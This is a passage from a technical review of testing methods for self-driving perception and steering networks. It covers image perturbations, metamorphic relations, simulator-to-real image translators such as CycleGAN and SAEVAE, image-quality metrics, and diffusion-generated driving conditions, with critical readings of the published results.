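| Change to the image | SegFormer, stored images (mIoU, %) | DAVE-2, Udacity (drives completed, %) | DAVE-2, Donkey Car (drives completed, %) |
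|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 41 | 96 | 100 |
| Blending two regions of the image | 41 | 54 | 90 |
| Snow | 64 | 30 | 96 |
| Fog | 56 | 54 | 90 |
| False colour | 50 | 24 | 82 |
| Contrast | 66 | 90 | 52 |
| Increased saturation | 65 | 68 | 46 |
| Shifting the image | – | 20 | 64 |

Noise harmed SegFormer more than any other group of image changes, yet DAVE-2 completed 87% of its noisy drives in Udacity and 99% in Donkey Car. Shifting and scaling the image exposed the most failures in both simulators, followed by changes of colour and tone. Noise may have caused fewer failures because it pushes the steering a little left in one frame and a little right in the next, whereas a shifted image pushes it the same way every time.

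The component-level and closed-loop tests in the snow row used different networks, tasks and images, so comparing them cannot show that component-level tests miss what closed-loop tests find. The results also differ between the two simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to how each one models the car's movement.

The strength of an image change mattered as much as its type. Scrambling the image's phase (the part of its frequency pattern that fixes where edges lie) did not lower SegFormer's score at the weakest setting, but lowered it by about two thirds at the strongest. Changing brightness and contrast hardly affected the score at any strength.

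Closed-loop testing also revealed a failure that a steering test would miss. With increased saturation, 27 of the 50 drives in Donkey Car timed out, and none ended because the car left the road.

The researchers then retrained both systems on altered images and tested them in simulated weather that the retraining had not included. SegFormer rose from 36.5% to 52.0% mIoU in fog and from 38.5% to 65.0% in rain. DAVE-2 completed 57% of its drives in fog instead of 14%, and 78% in snow instead of 35%. (The paper's largest gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, looks like a misprint. The seven failures it lists there imply a starting point of about 50%.)

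These gains are more convincing than DeepTest's because the weather effects in the final tests did not come from the filters used in retraining. But the retraining also added new scenes and roads, and both systems improved in clear conditions too. The contribution of the alterations is unknown without a second copy of each system retrained on the same scenes unaltered. DAVE-2 also drove less smoothly after retraining, with its sideways jitter in clear weather rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

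### Searching over roads and image changes together

A model may handle fog on a straight road and a sharp bend in clear air, but fail on a sharp bend in fog. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) therefore searches over road shapes and image changes together. Four numbers describe each test: how many turns the road has, how sharply it curves, which change the tool applies to the camera image, and how strongly.

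The tool uses an evolutionary search. It creates 75 tests, simulates each for 30 seconds, and scores it on measures that include how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. It then combines and slightly alters the most promising tests to make the next generation, and does this 50 times by default. The images need no labels because the simulator provides the lane's position.

A search can alter a curve slightly, but types of image change, such as snow, have no natural order to step through. Leonhard and colleagues solved this by ranking 49 image changes by how much they had harmed DAVE-2 in 2,450 simulated runs, so the search can move from one type to a slightly more harmful one. However, the ranking comes from one model and could misdirect the search on another system, since contrast did little harm in Udacity and a great deal in Donkey Car. The paper doesn't report how many failures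 the search finds, so any advantage over random choice remains unmeasured.

### When the label has to change with the image

So far, the right output has mostly been "the same as before". For traffic lights that would make a poor test, since a detector that reported every light as red would pass. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, use two relations. Weather and camera effects must leave the detected lights unchanged. If the tester changes the lights themselves, the output must change in the same way. With τ for the alteration, i for the image and m for the detector, the second relation is

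m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i))

In words, altering the image and then running the detector should give the same result as running the detector and then altering its output.

To turn a red light green, the tool cuts the light out of the image, fills the gap, shifts the light's hue, flips it upside down so that the lit lamp is in the right place, and blends it back in. It changes every red and green light in the image so that lights controlling the same direction still show the same color. Because the original images have labels, the tool can update each label to match the new color and score the detector with mAP.

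Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two datasets with twelve kinds of image alteration. On average, the alterations lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 39.8% of its original value. Retraining on altered images raised scores on altered test images by 67.5% and left scores on unaltered test images about the same.

Some of the lost accuracy came from flaws in the altered images. Reviewers judged 27.9% of them unnatural, and in many of the snow and fog images even people could not see the traffic lights. A detector that reports no light in such an image is arguably right, yet the relation counts it as a miss. When the researchers removed the unnatural images, the drop in mAP was smaller.

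### When the relation itself is false

Adding snow to an image does not move a parked car, so a test can require a detector's boxes to stay in the same place as long as the car remains visible. Speed need not stay the same, because a careful driver slows down in snow. Suppose one model drives at 50 km/h on a clear road and slows to 35 km/h when a tester adds snow, while a second model stays at 50. Which model fails depends only on the rule the tester chooses, since the first breaks a rule that speed should stay the same and the second breaks a rule that it should fall.

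In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Deng, Zheng and colleagues criticised earlier studies for using a few rules that did not reflect real traffic, and let testers write their own. Rules that require the car's behaviour to change are now common. For example, one in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down when the weather changes from sunny to rainy.

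Such rules can also be wrong. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into metamorphic relations. One relation required a car to slow down after the tool added a 50 km/h sign, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. Another required a car to keep its speed when a green light appeared, which is wrong if the car is stopped.

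Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of original and altered videos to 15 licensed drivers to measure how often the alarms were justified. In 29.3% of cases, the car's behaviour violated the relation and the drivers also judged it wrong. In another 14.8%, it violated the relation but the drivers did not judge it wrong, so about a third of the alarms were false. In one false alarm, the model kept its speed in a snowy scene and the drivers thought that was fine.

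The relations also missed about four in ten of the cases that the drivers considered wrong. In one case, a model slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers often disagreed, so their judgments are a rough standard.

Researchers have responded by restricting their tests. AutoMT selects original videos that suit the rule, for example by applying the speed-limit relation only to cars that exceed the limit. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) allows only changes that fit the system's operational design domain and sets separate tolerances for the path and detected objects. Leonhard and colleagues had three people limit each effect to the strongest level at which they could still tell how to drive.

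Human judgement is slow, but the automatic substitutes have flaws. Counting changed pixels does not work. Yuan and colleagues show that erasing most of a handwritten "1" changes fewer pixels than rotating it, but only the rotated digit is still readable. The test generator for vehicles that share sensor data discards a scene if no vehicle's own detector can find the inserted object. This removes botched images, but it also removes every valid scene in which all the detectors miss the object.

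Tests that stop at what people can see leave out fog too thick for anyone to read a traffic light through, though a real car can drive into such fog. In that case, the car should report low confidence and slow down rather than produce the same output as in clear air, so the test must check a different relation.

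## How are simulated images made to resemble the images a model was trained on?

Adding fog or noise to test images exposes failures by making a model's task harder. Engineers also alter test images to remove failures that would not occur on a real road. For example, a network trained on camera images may steer badly in a simulator only because the simulated asphalt is too smooth and the shadows too sharp.

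An image translator is a model that redraws an image from one domain to look like it came from another, while keeping its content. Engineers place it between the simulator and the system under test, so the system receives images closer to its training data. This adapts the test data without changing the system's weights.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways a simulator can mislead. The simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality (false alarms) or hide failures that would (false confidence). Image translators are supposed to reduce false alarms, but a translator that also smooths away a worn lane marking or a patch of glare can create false confidence.

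### CycleGAN and the problem of keeping the content

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two unpaired collections of images to train a translator. Training on paired images would be simplest, but it would require thousands of simulated streets, each matched with a photograph taken from the same spot, and few such pairs exist.

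One method for making simulated images resemble the training images builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator network that produces images with a discriminator network that learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

CycleGAN uses two generators and two discriminators to translate between simulated images, X, and real images, Y. Generator G makes a simulated image look real, and generator F makes a real image look simulated. Discriminator D_Y learns to distinguish real images from G's output, and D_X learns to distinguish simulated images from F's output.

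The discriminators check only whether an image looks as if it belongs to the right collection. If G turned every left bend into a convincing photograph of a right bend, D_Y would have no grounds to reject it. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which measures how much an image changes when both generators process it in turn:

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

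E_x and E_y are averages over the two collections, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. If G paints over a parked car, F has nothing from which to restore it, and the loss rises. The full training objective adds this loss to the two adversarial losses:

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10. The generators are trained to lower L and the discriminators to raise it.

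Cycle consistency penalises lost information, but not necessarily changed meaning. If both generators mirrored every image, the cycle would restore the original perfectly, yet every left bend would become a right bend in the translated image. Generators are unlikely to mirror whole scenes in practice, but a low cycle loss does not prove that an image's original labels are still correct after translation.

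### Neural style transfer

Neural style transfer needs only two images, one for content and one for style. To make a simulated road look real, an engineer uses the simulated image as the content and a photograph as the style. The method compares images using a network already trained to recognise objects, usually VGG-19. The network's early layers respond to colours and textures, while its deeper layers respond to objects and layout.

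*Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) gives the loss as

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

The content loss is the squared difference, position by position, between the new image's features and the content image's features at one deep layer. The style loss compares Gram matrices, which measure how strongly each pair of features occurs together, averaged over the whole image. Because averaging discards position, a Gram matrix can capture the texture of real asphalt without recording where the road was in the photograph.

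*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) describes a version of this process in which the computer starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the total loss is low. The process doesn't train a network. It is slow because the computer has to repeat the search for every image.

### Reconstruction error and SAEVAE

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network relies on regularities in its training images, such as sky at the top and a road that narrows towards the horizon. When an image lacks those regularities, the rebuilt copy is poor. The average difference between image and copy, called the reconstruction error, can therefore measure how far an image is from the training set.

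A low reconstruction error may mean that an image resembles the training set, or only that it contains little detail. For example, an autoencoder can rebuild a plain grey rectangle almost perfectly, even though the rectangle looks nothing like an image from a car's camera.

*Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (Amini and Nejati, 2024) applies this idea in an image translator called SAEVAE. SAEVAE combines a sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which only a few internal units respond strongly to any one image, with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds controlled randomness to the encoded image.

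The VAE first learns to rebuild real images, and its weights are then frozen. Next, the sparse autoencoder, written F_S, receives simulated images x and learns to minimise

L = ‖F_S(x) − x‖₁ + α ‖F*_V(F_S(x)) − F_S(x)‖₁

where F*_V is the frozen VAE. The first term keeps the translated image close to the original. The second is the VAE's reconstruction error on the translated image, which should fall as the image becomes more like the real ones. Suppose α is 1 and the VAE rebuilds a simulated image with an error of 0.20. Copying the image unchanged costs 0 + 0.20. Changing it by 0.05 in a way that halves the VAE's error costs 0.05 + 0.10, so training favours the change.

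After training, only the sparse autoencoder is needed to translate an image, which it does in a single pass. Training is also more stable than CycleGAN's because no networks are trained against each other.

### What Amini and Nejati found

Amini and Nejati compared the three translators on five networks. Four (Autumn, Chauffeur, Dave2 and Epoch) predict a steering angle from a camera image, and the fifth, YOLOv5, detects objects. YOLOv5 was trained on real images from KITTI and tested on Virtual KITTI. The steering networks were trained on the Udacity Jungle dataset and tested on images from the BeamNG simulator.

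Udacity Jungle is also simulated, as Amini and Nejati acknowledge, but they use it because its images closely resemble real ones. The steering results therefore show how well a translator converts images from one simulated domain to another, and may not apply to real roads.

In component-level tests, the steering networks had an average error of 0.245 on images from their training domain and 0.522 on BeamNG's images. SAEVAE reduced the error on BeamNG's images to 0.364 and CycleGAN reduced it to 0.469, while style transfer left it unchanged. The paper's reported gain of "up to 57%" is the share of the gap between the two errors that SAEVAE closed (0.158 of 0.277), while the error itself fell by 30%.

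Some of this gap may come from differences in driving rather than appearance. A human driver supplied the correct steering angles for Udacity Jungle, and BeamNG's built-in driver supplied them for the simulated images. If the two take bends differently, the networks will score worse on BeamNG's images however real they look.

For object detection, the paper reports that SAEVAE closes up to 19% of the gap, but the underlying scores are extremely low. At the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5 reached an mAP of 1.4% on real images, 0.65% on simulated images and 0.79% on simulated images translated by SAEVAE. CycleGAN and style transfer lowered the simulated score to 0.38% and 0.54%, respectively. A detector that scores 1.4% on images from its own training domain either barely works or was scored incorrectly, so these figures are weak evidence for or against any of the translation methods.

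In closed-loop tests, each steering network drove 100 random rural roads in BeamNG at 30 km/h, with no other traffic. The table shows how many times per road, on average, at least half of the car left its lane.

| Network | No translator | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| Dave2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
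| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

According to the paper, translators reduce the frequency and severity of failures by "up to 80%". The 80% comes from the safety margin of one network, Autumn. With the SAEVAE translator, Autumn kept closer to the middle of its lane, and its average margin rose from 1.18 to 2.13. Lane departures fell by 24% to 40%, depending on the network, but the fall for the Epoch network was not statistically significant.

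SAEVAE was also the fastest, at 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 0.30 for CycleGAN and 4.69 for style transfer. Without a translator, simulating one second of driving took 1.94 seconds. This rose to 2.11 seconds with SAEVAE, 2.72 with CycleGAN and 19.37 with style transfer, which makes style transfer too slow for most closed-loop testing.

Amini and Nejati also examined whether component-level errors predict closed-loop failures better after translation. If they do, engineers can replace some compute-heavy simulations with lighter tests on stored images. With SAEVAE, the correlation between steering error and the number of lane departures rose for three of the four networks, by 0.29 for Epoch, 0.87 for Autumn and 1.32 for Chauffeur. It fell by 0.10 for Dave2. Because correlations run from −1 to 1, Chauffeur's must have been −0.32 or lower on raw simulator images. Its component-level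 scores on those images were therefore misleading, since it tended to leave the lane less often on roads where its steering error was larger.

The correlation with the lane margin changed much less for most networks, although one measure of it fell by 0.34 for Epoch. CycleGAN improved agreement on lane departures for Dave2 and, less clearly, for Autumn. Style transfer raised both measures of this agreement only for Epoch, by 0.05 and 0.18.

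### Were the removed failures false?

Translating simulated images can reduce a network's failures by removing false alarms or by hiding real dangers, and the failure count alone does not show which happened. Suppose a network fails on 20 of 100 simulated roads before translation and on only 10 of those 20 afterward. The other 10 failures were false alarms if the network would handle those roads safely in reality, but real dangers if it would crash on them.

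To tell these cases apart, researchers need to drive the same network on matching physical roads. Amini and Nejati had no such runs, and no closed-loop runs in the Udacity domain either, so we can't tell from their study how many lane departures there should have been. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that even when a method improves on an untreated simulator, the remaining difference may still be unacceptable. They want studies to count the tests that pass in simulation but fail on the road, and the reverse.

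A few studies compare simulated driving with that of a physical car. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) reports that translating CARLA's images made a lane-keeping system drive more as it had in reality. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 450-metre street in Munich from recordings. A DAVE-2 network failed all three runs on raw CARLA images but completed all three on the rebuilt images, as it did on the real street. The failures in CARLA were therefore false alarms, at least on that street. However, the car in the rebuilt street was outside the driving corridor in 67.3% of its sampled positions, while the real car never was.

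### Do translated tests still find faults?

Amini and Nejati checked for lost faults indirectly, with five measures of test quality.

Two of the measures assess diversity, using features that VGG19 extracts from each image. Geometric diversity, the volume that these features span, stayed about the same after translation. For lane keeping, the features' standard deviation fell by 33% with SAEVAE and by 24% with CycleGAN. These measures can detect whether a translator makes all its images look alike, but not whether it removes the rare details that cause failures.

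Two more metrics, neuron coverage and surprise adequacy, measure coverage. Neuron coverage changed by less than 10 points in every case, but this means little because neuron coverage is a poor predictor of the faults a test set will find. Surprise adequacy, as used here, is the share of test images whose internal features lie unusually far from those of the training set. CycleGAN lowered it by 96 points for Dave2 and by 69 points for Epoch. Translation is meant to move images closer to the training set, so even a perfect translator would score badly on this metric, yet Amini and Nejati count the drop as a loss of quality.

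The last measure is meant to estimate how many faults a test set can reveal. It groups images by the network's internal response to them and counts the groups, assuming that failures in the same group share a cause. For Autumn, the number of groups rose from 2 on raw BeamNG images to 83 with SAEVAE and 98 with CycleGAN.

The count covers all test images, including those the network handles correctly, so a network with no faults could also produce 83 groups. The count may have risen because Autumn responded to nearly all raw BeamNG images in the same way, but responded differently to more road scenes after translation. That would make the tests more informative, but it is not evidence of 81 new faults. A more direct check would plant known faults in a network, for instance by removing all sharp left bends from its training data, and count how many the tests detect before and after translation.

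An independent inspector also looked at translated images and judged all of them valid. An image counted as valid if a person could recognise the road and vehicles well enough to assign a steering angle or detect the vehicles, so an image in which a bend had become slightly gentler would pass.

### Which image-quality scores predict a model's behaviour?

Engineers who cannot run a physical test for every translator need another way to choose one. Many papers report scores for the realism of the translated images. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested whether 13 such scores track the behaviour of the perception model that receives the images.

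The researchers compared CycleGAN with pix2pix, a GAN trained on paired images. The pix2pix generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real and that match the paired targets pixel by pixel. The inputs were label maps, in which each colour stands for a class such as road or vehicle, and the targets were the matching real images. The researchers saved each model after about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, which gave them good and bad versions to compare.

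The researchers tested YOLOv3, which detected vehicles in 1,064 matched pairs of images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, and DAVE-2, which steered a 1:16 scale car on an indoor track. For DAVE-2, they matched 197 simulated and real images by hand. All tests were component-level.

In Lambertenghi and Stocco's study of vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced images on which YOLOv3's errors were statistically indistinguishable from those on real images. For lane keeping, two of the three CycleGAN versions and one pix2pix version met the same standard. CycleGAN harmed detection in Amini and Nejati's study, which used the same two datasets. Lambertenghi and Stocco's result deserves more weight, however, because their detector had been trained on a large general dataset and worked.

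The scores predicted the model's behaviour poorly. The table shows how several of them correlated with the model's prediction error, using the most fully trained version of each translator. A useful score's correlations would all have the sign shown in the second column.

| Score | Expected sign | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Lane keeping, CycleGAN | Lane keeping, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
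| PSNR (pixel-by-pixel match with the real image) | − | −0.09 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.12 |
| SSIM (match in brightness, contrast and structure) | − | −0.02 | +0.26 | −0.39 | −0.15 |
| Perceptual loss (difference in a network's features) | + | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Segmentation error, general network | + | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Segmentation error, all task classes | + | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
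| Segmentation error, one class | + | +0.15 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.38 |

The problem is clearest with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely generated images match real ones pixel by pixel. For lane keeping with CycleGAN, images with higher PSNR led to smaller steering errors, as expected. For detection with pix2pix, higher PSNR went with larger errors, so choosing images by PSNR would have favored the worse ones.

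Scores that compare whole collections of images did better. The best known, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures the distance between two collections in the feature space of a pretrained network. Its correlation with prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping but only 0.24 for detection. A similar score, the Kernel Inception Distance, reached 0.54 on both tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only six translator versions. A score for a whole collection also cannot identify which individual images were translated badly.

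The one-class segmentation error was the only single-image score that correlated clearly, and in the expected direction, with prediction error for every translator version. Perceptual loss also always had the right sign, but its correlation was close to zero for detection with CycleGAN. To compute the segmentation error, Lambertenghi and Stocco trained SegFormer, the pixel-labelling network, on the classes that matter for each task, then checked whether the translated image still had vehicles, or road, in the same places as the original. Including the other classes weakened the correlation, presumably because a badly drawn tree does not affect steering. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 across translator versions, so the score explains at most about a third of the variation in prediction error. It is reasonable to use the score to filter out bad translations, but a low segmentation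 error does not guarantee that a translation is good.

### Have newer methods replaced these translators?

In a 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 14 studies used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Twelve used GANs, and six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a real scene in 3D from recordings, as *Cam2Sim* does. The review covers papers since 2018, and some of the diffusion studies generate traffic scenarios instead of images, so the counts do not show that any one technique is clearly ahead. The review does not list autoencoder translators such as SAEVAE separately.

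Researchers still build and use GANs, partly because they are fast. *HyPER-GAN* (2026) is a translator designed to run in real time inside game engines. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) cites Amini and Nejati's results as a reason to test networks on GAN-translated simulator images.

*A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) combines the two approaches. It passes images from Virtual KITTI and a video game through FLUX.2, a diffusion model, and then through REGEN, a translator trained to make CARLA's images look like real datasets. The combination worked better than either model alone. To check that translation preserved the images' content, the researchers compared the mIoU of pretrained networks on the images before and after translation. Lambertenghi and Stocco recommend a similar check.

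Video models may eventually make separate image translators unnecessary. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates camera images directly during closed-loop simulation. *NeuralSRender* (2026) turns CARLA scenes into realistic video, but its evaluation used that video to train perception models, not to test them.

Newer methods can still change the content of the images they translate. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists artefacts, hallucinated content and longer running times as continuing problems of generative methods. It also notes that a simulated car may respond to steering and braking differently from a real one, a gap that no image translator can close.

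## How are images of new driving conditions made to find new failures?

Image translators such as SAEVAE make simulated images look more like a network's training data. Similar tools can move an image away from the training data, turning a familiar road into one at night, in a desert or in a dust storm, to test whether the system can still drive there. This adapts the test data without changing the system's weights. However, the system may fail on a poorly generated image of a condition it could handle in reality.

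### DeepRoad's snow and rain

DeepTest imitated rain by drawing lines across an image and fog by overlaying a smoky pattern. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that because such images are unrealistic, nobody can tell whether an error comes from the driving network or from the test.

They generated weather with UNIT, which combines a GAN with autoencoders. UNIT has one encoder and one generator for each of two domains, such as sunny and snowy roads. The two encoders share a code, so a street in sunshine and the same street in snow should have the same encoding. To add snow, UNIT encodes a sunny image with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snowy generator. They trained it on sunny recordings from Udacity and 1,000 frames from each of two YouTube videos, one of heavy snow and one of hard rain.

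DeepRoad's consistency rule requires a network's steering angle for a snowy image to stay within a chosen number of degrees of its angle for the sunny original. The table shows the number of images on which each of three networks from the Udacity competition broke this rule.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
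| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both finished above Rwightman in the competition, yet Rwightman was by far the most consistent in snow.

Autumn's results for rain look odd because the error count is the same at thresholds of 10 and 40 degrees, which means all 5,279 errors exceeded 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement of each point from one frame to the next. UNIT redraws each frame separately, so textures may flicker, and optical flow would register the flicker as movement. If so, thousands of these errors came from the image generator. The study did not test either explanation.

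### How a diffusion model follows a description

UNIT needs a new collection of images for every new condition. A pretrained diffusion model needs only a description.

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the random noise added to images. It generates an image by starting with pure noise and repeatedly removing some of the noise it estimates, until a clean image remains.

In a conditional diffusion model, the network also receives a condition, such as the caption "a road in the desert". A setting called the guidance scale, w, exaggerates the caption's effect at each step:

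ε̂ = ε(x) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy image, c is the caption, ε(x) is the network's noise estimate without the caption, and ε(x, c) is its estimate with the caption. If w is 1, the result is the estimate with the caption. If w is 10, the caption changes the estimate ten times as much. A high w makes the desert more obvious but can also bend or widen the road.

### New scenery inside a running simulator

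Baresi and colleagues used pretrained diffusion models to change the camera images from a simulator. They compared three methods, all with a text guidance scale of 10.

- **Instruction editing** gives a model called InstructPix2Pix the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". A second guidance scale controls how closely the result follows the original image. The model may redraw anything, including the road.
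- **Inpainting** protects the road. The simulator knows which pixels show the road and supplies an exact mask. Stable Diffusion then repaints everything else to match a description. The road cannot move, but it also keeps its old lighting, so a sunlit strip of asphalt may run through a night scene.
- **Inpainting with refinement** blends the two parts. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the inpainted image and uses another model, ControlNet, to remove it. Large shapes survive because the process does not start from pure noise. ControlNet also receives a map of the edges in the original image, which helps to hold the road's outline in place.

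The software then checks that the road is still the same. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and altered images, and the software scores how well the two areas match, from 0 to 1. It discards any image that scores below 0.9 and generates another. Lambertenghi and Stocco had found this one-class segmentation score to be the most useful single-image measure for translated images.

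Diffusion models are too slow for a running simulation and may draw different trees in every frame, so Baresi and colleagues used distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. They trained a separate CycleGAN for each combination of driving condition and diffusion method, using 2,000 pairs of original and altered images. A CycleGAN redraws an image in 12 milliseconds, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 seconds for the diffusion models, and its scenery is more consistent from frame to frame.

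During a test, the driving system receives only the redrawn images, while the simulator still calculates the car's movement. A failure is a collision or lane departure.

Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain, the two conditions used in DeepRoad, because a slippery road may require different steering and their method changes only the road's appearance. They kept "winter", although a model prompted with "winter" may well generate snow.

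### What the generated conditions found

The researchers chose 52 conditions, covering weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. They used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to estimate how far each condition was from the driving systems' training images. They then picked three near conditions (sunny, summer and afternoon), three intermediate ones (autumn, desert and winter) and three far ones (dust storm, forest and night).

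Four lane-keeping systems each drove in the Udacity simulator under the nine conditions, with each condition generated by each of the three methods. These 108 simulations produced 600 failures.

| Method | Images rejected by the road check | Failures, near conditions | Failures, intermediate | Failures, far | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
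| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

In the simulator's own conditions, which include night, rain, snow and fog, the four systems failed 31 times. The paper therefore reports 20 times as many failures with generated conditions, but it doesn't say how many runs produced the 31. If each system drove once in each of eight built-in conditions, there would be 32 runs with about one failure each. The generated conditions caused 5.6 failures per run, which would be less than six times as many. Most of the extra failures came from the intermediate and far conditions. In the three near conditions, instruction editing caused 35 failures, slightly more than the 31 in the simulator's own conditions, and the two inpainting methods caused 12 and 22.

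The 600 failures also come from fewer than 600 separate faults. A system called Epoch failed in 87.5% of the track's sections in the far conditions generated by instruction editing, while no system failed in more than 17.5% of them in the simulator's own conditions. A system that fails almost everywhere probably has one general problem with the images, so counting every departure from the lane adds little information.

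Distillation made the tests fast enough to be practical. A run took 16.0 minutes with a CycleGAN and 15.7 without one, an increase of about 2%. The percentage was small partly because the simulator was already slow, taking 471 milliseconds per step, mostly for logging and communication. In a simulator that produces 30 images a second, a 12-millisecond delay would take up more than a third of the time available for each image. The 2% also excludes training the CycleGANs, which took more than 150 hours of GPU time.

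Baresi and colleagues then tried the method on city driving in CARLA. They tested InterFuser, which combines three cameras with lidar, in ten scenarios. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit nothing with CARLA's default appearance, but it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with generated conditions. The generated tests covered nine conditions and the baseline only one, so they had more chances to find a failure. Redrawing three larger images also increased the time by about 20%.

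For these tests, the check also covered pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. It confirms that a traffic light is still in the same place, but not that it is still red. If a CycleGAN blurred a small red lamp or changed its colour, errors in the images may have caused some of the 25 violations. The tests left the lidar data unchanged. That is reasonable when only the background changes, but in a real dust storm the lidar would lose accuracy along with the cameras.

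The researchers also adapted the lane-keeping systems by training them further on a mix of original and generated images. Failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. Because the simulator's weather is rendered separately from the generated images, this suggests that some of those images had exposed real weaknesses. Some of the gain may simply have come from the extra training.

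### How reliable is the check on the road?

To evaluate the automatic check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and altered images and asked whether the road was the same. The check had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the other half. For 87 pairs, at least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer.

| | People said the road was the same | People said it had changed |
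|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3%, which is the 3 invalid images that the check accepted divided by all 87 pairs. A false-positive rate is normally the share of invalid images that pass. People judged 23 images invalid, so that rate is about 13%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 32%.

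A tester may care more about the images that reach the driving system, which are the ones the check accepted. Of those 51 images, 3 (about 6%) were invalid. The check also rejected 16 of the 64 valid images (25%), which wastes time but does not produce false failures.

Even these figures may be too favourable. They leave out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. The participants also saw images from the diffusion models, while the simulator used CycleGAN copies, which can add their own errors. One bad frame among 2,000 may not matter, because the car can correct its steering in the next frame, but a CycleGAN that redraws the same bend wrongly in every frame could push the car off the road.

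### Why did the least realistic images cause the most failures?

Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, or 69%. In a second survey, people rated its images as less realistic than those from either kind of inpainting, so the driving systems may have been reacting to poor image quality.

Baresi and colleagues partly accept this, writing that unrealistic images may mislead a driving system even after passing the check. They also point out that the edited images were further from the training data, with average reconstruction errors of 0.074 to 0.218, compared with 0.067 to 0.082 for the two inpainting methods. They still consider the tests valid because the roads had passed the check.

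The failure counts fit the second explanation. In the near conditions, edited images had a reconstruction error of 0.074, about the same as inpainted ones, and caused 35 failures. The inpainting methods caused between 12 and 61 failures per group of conditions. Editing caused unusually many failures only where its images were much further from the training data. But reconstruction error rises for both a convincing dust storm and a smear of false colour, so it can't be used to tell whether the failures were real.

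Realism ratings also cannot establish how dangerous the new conditions are. Inpainting leaves the road pixels unchanged, but real darkness and dust alter the road as well as the trees beside it, and a lane-keeping system depends mostly on the road. Inpainted scenes may therefore be too easy, even if they look good, while edited scenes may be too hard. The true danger probably lies between the two, and estimating it would require real images of the same conditions. A related question is whether a driving system relies on the same parts of generated and real scenes.

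A later test tool, *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applies Stable Diffusion XL at a more cautious strength of 0.2, which keeps each result close to the original image. The model is also instructed to avoid distorted or cartoonish pictures. Small changes are less likely to distort the road in the image, but they also limit how different the new condition can be.

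### Simulators learned from recordings

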